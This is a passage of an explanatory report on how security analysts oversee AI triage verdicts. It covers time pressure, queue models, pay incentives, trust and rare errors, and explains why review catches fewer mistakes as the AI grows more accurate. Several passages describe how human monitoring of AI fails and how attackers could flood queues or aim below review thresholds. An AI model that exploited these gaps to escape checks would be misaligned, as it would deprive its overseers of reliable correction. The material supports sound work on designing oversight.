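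People who first disagreed with a correct AI answer switched to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had already reached the right answer kept it 80% of the time. That high rate may not apply to analysts who see the verdict as soon as the ticket opens, because they may not have formed an answer of their own.

Independent judgement did about 12 percentage points worse than advice on the cases the AI got wrong, but it came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A security team that cares mainly about wrong benign verdicts should look at those cases separately before adopting the method.

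Going by the Microsoft figures, the method could work better there. If two analysts without AI each flag 83% of attacks and 35% of harmless emails, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag 69% of attacks and 12% of harmless emails. The analysts who saw the verdict caught fewer attacks (54%) and flagged more harmless emails (14%). At the speeds in the trial, the two analysts would need about 65 minutes for 20 emails instead of 36.

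Their mistakes would probably be related, though. An ordinary email that looks suspicious to one analyst may well look suspicious to another, so the second analyst would remove fewer false alarms. Cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead many people too. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person sided with the AI in 53% of the cases where it was wrong and the first person was right.

### Attacks and analysts that differ from the average

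Giving every missed phishing email the same average weight can lead a team to a policy that suits none of its alerts. Suppose nine in ten missed phishing emails are worth two harmless emails each, because they reach people with little access, while the tenth reaches the finance department and is worth 50. The average is 6.8, which favours having analysts review every alert with the verdict in view. But the team would do better to auto-close benign verdicts on ordinary mailboxes and have analysts judge the finance department's mail without seeing the verdict.

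The trial's averages may also not describe any individual analyst. The figures would look the same if about a third of the analysts approved every benign verdict without review and the rest flagged 83% of attacks and about 22% of harmless emails. That majority would be reviewing better than the group without AI. Bono did not publish individual results, and each analyst saw only one false benign verdict, which is too few to tell a careless analyst from an unlucky one.

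If every analyst has moved their threshold a little, a manager can tell them how much damage a missed attack can do, but if a third have stopped checking, the manager needs to find out who they are and why.

One reason analysts accept AI verdicts without checking them might be that checking isn't worth the effort to them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can delegate a task to an AI and then choose how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker weighs that effort against the chance that the AI is wrong, the chance of finding the error, and what they gain by fixing it. In one example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker can therefore check less than the employer would like without misjudging anything.

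Huang and colleagues also found that small differences in ability can produce large differences in behaviour. A worker who is slightly worse at finding errors may not check, because the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. Two analysts with similar skills could therefore catch very different shares of the AI's errors, even though neither is biased.

The trial's pay scheme, which rewarded speed as well as accuracy, had this problem. Accepting all 20 benign verdicts without review would have scored slightly more than analysts averaged by reviewing them, and would have saved about 36 minutes. An analyst who knew the scoring and cared only about the money had no reason to read those emails, but many analysts clearly read them anyway.

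An analyst may be reprimanded for a long queue but get no credit for catching a wrong verdict. Another may be blamed for every attack they approve as harmless but not for delays, and so check more than the employer would choose to pay for. Training analysts to recognise automation bias would not change these incentives. The employer could instead give them credit for catching wrong verdicts, or make the logs quicker to open.

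## What time pressure does to review

An analyst who receives 50 alerts an hour can rarely spend ten minutes checking a doubtful verdict, as one who receives 5 can. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether haste increases wrong acceptances, partly because "time pressure" can mean several things.

### Deadlines, queues and speed targets

- **A deadline on each case** limits how long an analyst has for one alert. Example: a contract promises the customer a decision within 15 minutes.
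- **A long queue** sets no limit for any single alert, but each minute spent on one delays the rest. Example: 60 alerts are waiting when the shift starts.
- **A speed target** rewards analysts for working fast or penalises them for working slowly. Example: a manager ranks analysts by the number of alerts they close.

Time pressure doesn't depend only on queue length. A speed target still applies when the queue is empty, and a long queue may not hurry an analyst whose manager tolerates delay. Most of the experiments below tested deadlines.

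In the case of the clerk's Jakarta login, which the AI wrongly judged benign, haste could affect the review at three points:

1. **The analyst reads the verdict first**, because that is the quickest way to find out what the alert is about. "Benign" then becomes the starting point. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, describe earlier research in which people short of time stopped adjusting away from a starting point sooner.
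2. **The analyst opens fewer sources.** The login record is already on the screen, but the mail log is in another system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite an experiment with medical images in which hurried people with an automated aid searched the images less.
3. **The analyst stops at the first evidence that agrees.** The Jakarta address does belong to a VPN provider, so the analyst approves the verdict without looking for a forwarding rule.

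A search that stops early should mainly produce misses. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searched X-rays for dangerous items, and time pressure reduced their accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Each time, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

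A wrong acceptance meant that a person's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, used for a genetic test, and they then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. Both totals include estimates for images that the AI judged correctly, so 7% understates how often people accepted the AI's advice when it was wrong.

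The countdown seemed to make these mistakes larger. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 varied cases, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from errors 4 points smaller with the countdown to errors 21 points larger.

The evidence that people relied more on the AI with the countdown is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI suggest 40% would settle on about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. A shift of that size would change an analyst's verdict between benign and malicious only if the analyst were nearly undecided.

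### Whether the advice comes first

Swaroop and colleagues found a larger effect in one of two experiments. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured how often people followed the AI when it did not recommend the best medicine. People under time pressure saw a timer count down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but they could keep working after it ran out.

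In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's advice before answering followed its poor recommendations 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, so the pressure may have carried over into the blocks without timers.

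The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people the same condition for 20 minutes:

| When the advice appeared | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Varied, sometimes none | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

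Only the rise from 41% to 59% was clearly larger than chance would explain. Some of that rise came from people accepting medicines that were inferior but not wrong.

Most of the damage did not show in the overall scores. With the timer, people who saw the advice first worked nearly twice as fast, and their average score fell only from 77% to 74%, so a manager who tracked only those two measures would probably consider the timer a success.

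Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that the effect of time pressure depended on whether the aid's advice came before or after the person's own inspection. They gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays. When the advice came first, the shorter limit reduced performance both with and without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without an aid.

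*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation based on two earlier studies. In one, people saw an AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people gave their own answer first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's. In both studies, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first. Most approval steps show the AI's verdict first, so analysts in a hurry would tend to accept it.

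However, a first answer offers little protection if the person had too little time to form it. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then had unlimited time to give a final answer.

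People changed 17.7% of their answers after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. The shorter view made their first answers less accurate, so they disagreed with the system more often. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if their first answer was a guess and 7% if they had been certain.

When the system was wrong, people were less accurate than in their own first answers, by 44% after the 2-second view and 31% after the 10-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also found no significant effect.

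### Where haste made no difference or helped

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. When people with unlimited time consulted it, they followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% for people with 30 seconds per puzzle. The hurried group also followed its right answers less often (67.4% versus 80.3%).

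One possible reason is that using this AI took time. People had to open a chat, ask a question, read the reply and type an answer, and unfinished puzzles counted as wrong. In an approval step, by contrast, the verdict is already on the screen, and accepting it is usually the fastest option.

The time limit made successful corrections rarer. Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less than without a time limit. More people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. An analyst choosing only between benign and malicious cannot make that mistake, because rejecting the wrong verdict leaves the right one.

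Time pressure can also improve results by stopping people from overruling good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up study suggests this benefit occurs only when the target is hard to find. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial also rejected many correct verdicts, so hurrying them might have reduced those mistakes but increased wrong acceptances.

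People may also use automation more without changing how they work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions with the help of software. Participants used the software more often when time ran short, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly.

### How far the experiments apply to alerts

The tasks in these experiments involved tumours, puzzles, faces, luggage and missiles, and most participants were not experts in them. Most of the experiments also showed all the evidence on one screen. In a SOC, an analyst in a hurry might never open the decisive log, so time pressure could have a larger effect on wrong acceptances.

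But unlike most participants, analysts can escalate a doubtful alert to a colleague, mark it uncertain or leave it in the queue. If approval is a working safeguard, analysts should use these options under pressure, but experiments that force an answer cannot test whether they do.

The AI in some of these experiments was also wrong much more often than a good triage system would be. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, which gave people more chances to notice its mistakes. The experiments were short too, whereas a SOC may be under pressure for months. Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timer was removed, so careful checking may not return by itself once a team clears its backlog.

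Microsoft's trial involved real security analysts, but it rewarded speed in every group, so it cannot show how much the reward affected their decisions.

### How a longer queue raises the price of checking

A reviewer may have good reason to check less when the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of people who check an AI's work while other tasks wait. The model has not been fitted to data on real reviewers.

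The reviewer glances at each AI output and estimates the chance that it is wrong, π. They then choose how many minutes, r, to spend checking it. Three other quantities matter:

- **K** is the cost of missing an error.
- **κ** is the rate at which checking reduces the chance of missing it.
- **θ** is the price of a minute of the reviewer's attention.

The reviewer chooses r to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

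θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first part is the cost of the time spent checking. The second is the expected cost of an error that survives the check. Starting a check is worthwhile only if its first moments save more than they cost, which gives a threshold for π:

π* = θ / (κK)

The reviewer passes anything below the threshold unchecked and spends (1/κ) × ln(π/π*) minutes checking anything above it. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more tasks, so θ rises. This raises the threshold, and the reviewer spends less time even on the outputs they still check.

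To apply this to alerts, suppose one analyst reviews an AI's benign verdicts. Nine in ten are routine, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the tenth is doubtful, with an 8% chance. Opening and closing an alert takes one minute, and every five minutes of checking halves the chance of missing an error. Missing an error does as much harm as delaying a single alert by 60 hours (3,600 minutes).

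Here κ is about 0.139 per minute, so κK is about 500 minutes. The threshold is therefore the waiting that one minute of checking causes, divided by 500:

| Alerts per hour | Waiting caused by a minute of checking | Threshold | Check on a routine alert | Check on a doubtful alert | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 0.5% | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 71% |
| 15 | 5 minutes | 1% | none | 15 minutes | 41% |
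| 21 | 10 minutes | 2% | none | 10 minutes | 35% |
| 33 | 20 minutes | 4% | none | 5 minutes | 24% |

The waiting times come from a standard formula for queues with random arrivals, and the alert rates are rounded. The example leaves out two parts of the full model. The full model multiplies the value it assigns to a minute by the arrival rate, which would make the threshold rise faster, and it counts the later work that missed errors create.

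At 15 alerts an hour, this analyst approves nine in ten verdicts without checking them. These approvals would look like rubber-stamping in the log, but the analyst is neither tired nor biased and is following the policy with the lowest total loss.

In the example, auto-closing routine alerts could help when the analyst is short of time. At 33 alerts an hour, the analyst spends a minute opening and closing each routine alert and catches no errors among them. If the team auto-closed those alerts, about three doubtful ones an hour would remain. Under the same rule, the analyst would check each for about 13 minutes, and the catch rate across all the AI's verdicts would rise from 24% to 40%. At 5 alerts an hour, auto-closing would do harm, because the analyst has time to check the routine verdicts, which contain more than half of the errors.

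This assumes that the team can tell routine verdicts from doubtful ones. The model also assumes that a reviewer can roughly judge the risk at a glance. A convincing explanation for a wrong benign verdict could make the risk look lower than it is and keep the alert below the threshold.

Risk and workload may also rise together. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows with the same arrival rate. The one with more risky outputs has a threshold of about 33%, compared with 11% for the other, because the risky outputs take up more of the reviewers' time. In a SOC, an intruder moving from machine to machine could set off many alerts in an hour, so analysts might check each one less just when an attack is under way.

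Bartolucci and Vivo warn that attackers who learn which cases get little review can design attacks that fall just below the review threshold, and they suggest making some checks random. An attacker could also trigger a flood of harmless alerts to lengthen the queue and raise the threshold.

### Paying for speed or accuracy

A speed target gives analysts a personal reason to hurry, even when no other alerts are waiting and an extra check would delay nobody. Suppose analysts have to average three minutes per alert. One who spends 20 minutes on the clerk's login must then get through 17 other alerts in two minutes each to meet the target.

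Shaw and Nave tested rewards for accuracy instead. In an experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. That group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group with no bonus or feedback. It also followed 92% of the chatbot's right answers, compared with 88%, so it was better at telling good advice from bad.

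The experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which one helped. A SOC could easily pay analysts for accuracy, but immediate feedback is harder to provide because usually nobody knows at the time whether a benign verdict was right.

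## Why review weakens as the model becomes more accurate

A more accurate AI gives analysts fewer wrong verdicts to catch. Analysts may also catch a smaller share of them, for six reasons: they have less reason to put effort into checking, their trust grows with each uneventful approval, few wrong closures are discovered, their skills fade, rare errors are harder to spot, and the remaining errors look right to people too. Experiments provide some support for the effects on effort, trust and rare errors. The arguments about undiscovered mistakes and fading skills rely more on mathematical models.

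### When a check stops being worth the time

It makes sense for an analyst to check a verdict only if:

chance the verdict is wrong × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of wrong verdicts, and each catch saves 2,000 minutes of later work. Checking then saves time on average if more than 0.625% of verdicts are wrong, because 0.00625 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 10. If the AI is wrong on 1% of 1,000 verdicts, an analyst who checks only when it saves time will check them all and catch eight of the ten errors. If the AI is wrong on 0.5%, the analyst will check none and miss all five errors. Halving the AI's error rate therefore raises the number of missed errors from two to five.

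The analyst is right to stop checking in this example. Checking would take 167 hours and save 133 hours of later work by catching four of the five errors.

Effort stops abruptly here because every check takes the same ten minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who can also choose how long to look. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average if there is one, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. Checking pays only if the AI is wrong more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) of the time, or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes, a formula like the one in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model. It gives these results:

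| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors missed, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI improves from 10% wrong to 1% wrong, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches falls from 92% to 15%, so the same number get through. The improvement only saves the reviewer time. Fewer errors get through only once the AI is so accurate that the reviewer stops checking.

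This assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time but the reviewer believes the rate is 0.5%, the reviewer checks nothing and misses errors in 5% of outputs instead of 0.85%.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common, but the change was all-or-nothing and came near the break-even point. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and accepted a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The reviewer's instructions stated the costs, which analysts seldom know, so people may respond less sharply. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people checked more when checking took less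 effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's phishing trial. With one benign verdict in 20 wrong, review was worthwhile if catching an attack mattered more than avoiding about 4.9 false alarms. With one in 200 wrong, analysts who performed as they did in the trial would wrongly flag 14% of the 199 harmless emails, or about 28, and have a 54% chance of catching the one attack. Catching an attack would then have to matter more than avoiding about 52 false alarms.

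With the better AI, each catch would take 20 to 28 hours of work instead of two or three. At $60 an hour, that is about $1,200 to $1,700. If the average missed phishing email costs a company $500, review is worth paying for with the weaker AI but not with the better one. If the analysts' catch rate also fell, to 20%, while they flagged as many harmless emails as before, catching an attack would have to be worth about 139 false alarms for review to be worthwhile.

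### The price of keeping people vigilant

An employer could try to pay analysts enough to keep them checking. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves, which they call a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer might respond by delaying the better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

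Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. An invented example shows how it works. A careful check costs the analyst $2 of effort and finds 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every verdict that turns out right:

| AI's error rate | How much checking raises the chance of the bonus | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
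|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 percentage points | $25 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | $250 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | $2,500 |

The employer pays nearly all of this money for verdicts that the AI would have got right alone. Yin and colleagues show that pay under such a scheme must rise at least in proportion to 1 ÷ the error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the rise, but pay still grows without limit if it depends only on whether the final verdicts were right.

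That condition allows a possible solution, which is for the employer to pay only for confirmed catches. At an error rate of 1%, a careful analyst would earn $250 on about 8 verdicts in 1,000, which costs the employer $2 per verdict. At 0.1%, the analyst would earn the $2,500 reward about once in 1,250 verdicts, perhaps too rarely to stay attentive. Yin and colleagues propose adding deliberate AI errors so that reviewers have something to find however accurate the AI is.

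*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without a reason to check tended to accept AI recommendations, even when their own judgement would have been better. Bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence improved the joint results of people and AI, but also led people to complete fewer tasks and sometimes to rely too little on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

Checking stays worthwhile for longer as an AI improves if analysts can tell where it is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton notes that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The ten-minute check described earlier is worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.625%. If an AI is wrong on 0.5% of every kind of alert, the analyst checks none of them. Another AI might have the same overall error rate but be wrong on 4.1% of alerts about cloud accounts,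 which make up a tenth of the queue, and on 0.1% of the rest. The analyst would then check only the cloud alerts and catch about two-thirds of all the AI's errors.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Few experiments have varied an AI's accuracy and measured how hard people work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics for a software job. The applications came from a database of real people's test scores, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

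Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, an AI that was right 85% of the time, an AI that was right 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, had practice rounds with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also judged applications less accurately. That difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not when decisions were scored simply as right or wrong.

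Dell'Acqua found that all three kinds of AI improved recruiters' accuracy on average, and that recruiters with the perfect AI did best. Popular accounts sometimes overstate the harm from high-quality AI in this study. For example, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick as writing that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that, over some range, a better AI can reduce people's effort enough to cancel its advantage. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model predicts this effect. In the model, people check everything when the AI is useless and have no need to check when it is perfect, so mistakes happen only in between. But the model assumes that anyone who checks gets the right answer. The experiment compared AIs that were wrong 15% and 25% of the time. A triage system wrong on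 1% of alerts might be accurate enough that reduced effort no longer cancels its advantage, and an analyst who relied on it completely would do better than either group of recruiters could with careful work.

More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI and worse with the other two, apparently because they went against the AI's advice more often. Senior SOC analysts might likewise be the best reviewers of a mediocre AI but overrule a very good one too often.

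In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on detecting lies, people were right 57% of the time with a low-accuracy model and 76% of the time with a model that was itself right 90% of the time. They relied on the better model too little, since always following it would have brought them to about 89%. Overruling good advice does not mean that people catch the bad advice, because someone who overrules an AI more or less at random rejects many right answers and corrects few wrong ones.

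### How trust grows while mistakes stay hidden

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how accurate their AI was, but security analysts usually have to judge accuracy from experience. With a good AI, that experience includes few errors.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied.

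So predictability mattered, but the finding alone does not show that people watch a more reliable system less closely than a less reliable one that is equally consistent. Still, a very accurate AI is likely to seem consistent, because an analyst may go weeks without seeing it make a mistake.

People noticed failures efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was, when watching for malfunctions was their only task. This suggests assigning approvals to someone with no competing work, although reviewers in a SOC always have the rest of the queue to attend to.

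Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the automation's reliability in two studies with a similar flight task. People trusted a more reliable system more and monitored it less well. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same two studies and also found that people who reported more trust monitored worse.

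The flight studies tested whether people noticed failures by themselves, so the errors were missed detections. Approving a verdict is closer to the task in a radiology experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

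These are large effects from a short run of good advice. But every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the later mistakes they would have made anyway.

Which mistakes disappear first may also matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. If developers fix a triage system's mistakes on easy alerts first, they remove the mistakes that did most to keep analysts suspicious.

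Analysts usually don't learn about the errors they missed, so experience doesn't correct their misplaced trust. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers catch. An analyst who stops checking stops finding errors, which makes the AI appear perfect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

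A long record of approvals without complaints can therefore look like much stronger evidence of the AI's accuracy than it is. Lijo calculates that a reviewer must fully check 352 outputs, and find them all right, to be 95% confident that an AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. An analyst who has approved 352 benign verdicts without a complaint may feel that confident. But if the analyst properly checked only 20 and skimmed the rest, the AI could still be wrong up to 14% of the time.

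### Rare errors and less practice

People also overlook things that seldom appear, even when they are looking for them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed targets more often when the targets were rarer. In one of the studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images were targets. Wrong benign verdicts from a good triage system would be far rarer than those targets.

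Taking a majority vote usually reduced mistakes, but it increased misses when the target was rarest. If each of three people independently has a 55% chance of missing a target, the majority misses it 57% of the time. A team that has several analysts review a benign verdict would do better to investigate the alert whenever any one of them objects, although this would cause more false alarms.

Part of this effect is good judgement, since analysts should require more evidence before flagging an attack when attacks are rare, but the team's catch rate still falls.

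Practice may decline as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model of skill in which people learn by dealing with an AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skills, they must work through at least this share of cases without leaning on it:

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Suppose an analyst gains ten times as much skill from working through one AI failure as they lose on each case they leave to the AI. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, the analyst must work through half of all cases to maintain their skill. If it fails on 1%, they must work through 91% of all cases.

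The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper also finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves if people learn something from checking correct outputs. But with the same numbers, if a correct output teaches half as much as a failure, the share rises only from about 15% to 17%. An analyst who opens the logs for a harmless login probably does learn what harmless logins look like, so analysts' skills may depend more on how much they check than on how often the AI fails.

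Evidence from real workplaces is limited. Clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided after they started using AI, which suggests that skills can fade, but does not show that they fade faster when the AI is more accurate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also predicts a slower loss of expertise when AI takes over entry-level work, but this is an economic theory, and the loss would take years to appear.

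### Errors that look right to people too

A catch rate can fall even if analysts stay just as careful. Suppose an AI makes two kinds of mistake. Some are obvious, such as overlooking a malware warning in the alert itself, and analysts catch 85% of them. Others are convincing, such as calling the clerk's Jakarta login harmless because it came from a VPN, and analysts catch 10% of them. The developer then releases a better version, and each version judges 10,000 alerts:

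| | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 800 | 200 | 680 + 20 = 700 | 70% |
| New version | 13 | 87 | 11 + 9 = 20 | 20% |

The new version's remaining errors are harder for the analysts to catch. The analysts have not become lazier or more trusting, so pay and training aimed at carelessness would do little for this team. Access to other evidence, such as the mail logs, might help a lot.

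*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found signs that a model's mistakes often look right to people. The analysis covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People who directly saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

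The model had low confidence in its answers to these questions. When a triage system gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, an analyst has even less reason to double-check it.

People can also miss this kind of error even when they check diligently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

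When an analyst and an AI agree, their opinions can seem independent even if they relied on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, which is called correlation neglect. For example, if the AI and the analyst both judged a login harmless because of its VPN address, they have only one piece of evidence between them.

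Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to verify another creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. If two systems are each wrong on 1% of alerts and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 alert in 10,000. If half of their errors are the same, both will be wrong on about 50 in 10,000.

### Whether fewer errors get through in total

A lower catch rate may not matter if the AI makes far fewer errors. The share of verdicts that are wrong and get past the analyst is:

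e × (1 − c)

where e is the AI's error rate and c is the catch rate. For the two versions above, and for a plan that expects analysts to go on catching 70%, 10,000 verdicts give these totals:

| | e | c | Wrong verdicts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 (3%) |
| New version, as planned | 1% | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 (0.3%) |
| New version, in fact | 1% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 (0.8%) |

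The better AI is clearly worth having in this example, since it cuts missed errors by nearly three-quarters. But the plan underestimates how many errors will still be missed by a factor of almost three. A manager who expects 30 missed errors might use the new version on administrators' accounts, but might decide against it if they expected 80.

The team's records would make the plan look cautious. The number of errors caught falls from 700 to 20, which suggests that the AI has become 35 times as accurate, when the true figure is only ten.

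No experiment appears to have measured security analysts' catch rates with both a weaker and a stronger AI, so the fall from 70% to 20% is only an illustration. Even if analysts caught none of the new version's 100 errors, fewer would get through than the 300 missed with the old version. For the same alerts, a more accurate AI can increase missed errors only if its error rate is higher than the percentage of alerts where the old AI was wrong and reviewers missed it, which was 3% in this example.

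Modest improvements are therefore riskier than large ones. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, analysts miss more errors than before whenever their catch rate drops below 40%. At a catch rate of 20%, they miss 400 errors instead of 300.

In Qi and Wang's model, a better AI improves joint results if people judge it correctly, because they sensibly move their effort to other work. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes joint results worse. If they underrate it, results still improve, but more slowly.

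More alerts can cancel the gain from a more accurate model. The new version reduces missed errors from 3% of verdicts to 0.8%, so their number returns to its old level if the volume grows 3.75 times. At 40,000 verdicts, 320 errors get through. Naito makes the same point about courts, patent offices and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit more work than reviewers can check. Attackers can similarly flood an alert queue.

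Handling more alerts does not always make a team less safe, however. If the team also uses the better AI on alerts it used to leave uninvestigated, some of its 320 missed errors will be attacks that nobody would have looked for before. To see whether the team is safer, a manager would have to compare the attacks missed before and after the change across all alerts, including those that used to get no verdict.

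If analysts catch obvious and convincing errors at the same rates as before, a more accurate version of the AI leads to more missed errors only if it makes more convincing errors than the old one. Suppose the old version made 1,000 errors in 10,000 verdicts and analysts missed 300 of them. The new version makes 500 errors, of which 100 are obvious and 400 convincing. Analysts catch 85 of the obvious errors and 40 of the convincing ones, so they miss 375, although the AI makes half as many errors. This could happen if the new version writes better explanations, so that a mistake that used to look odd now reads like a careful investigation.

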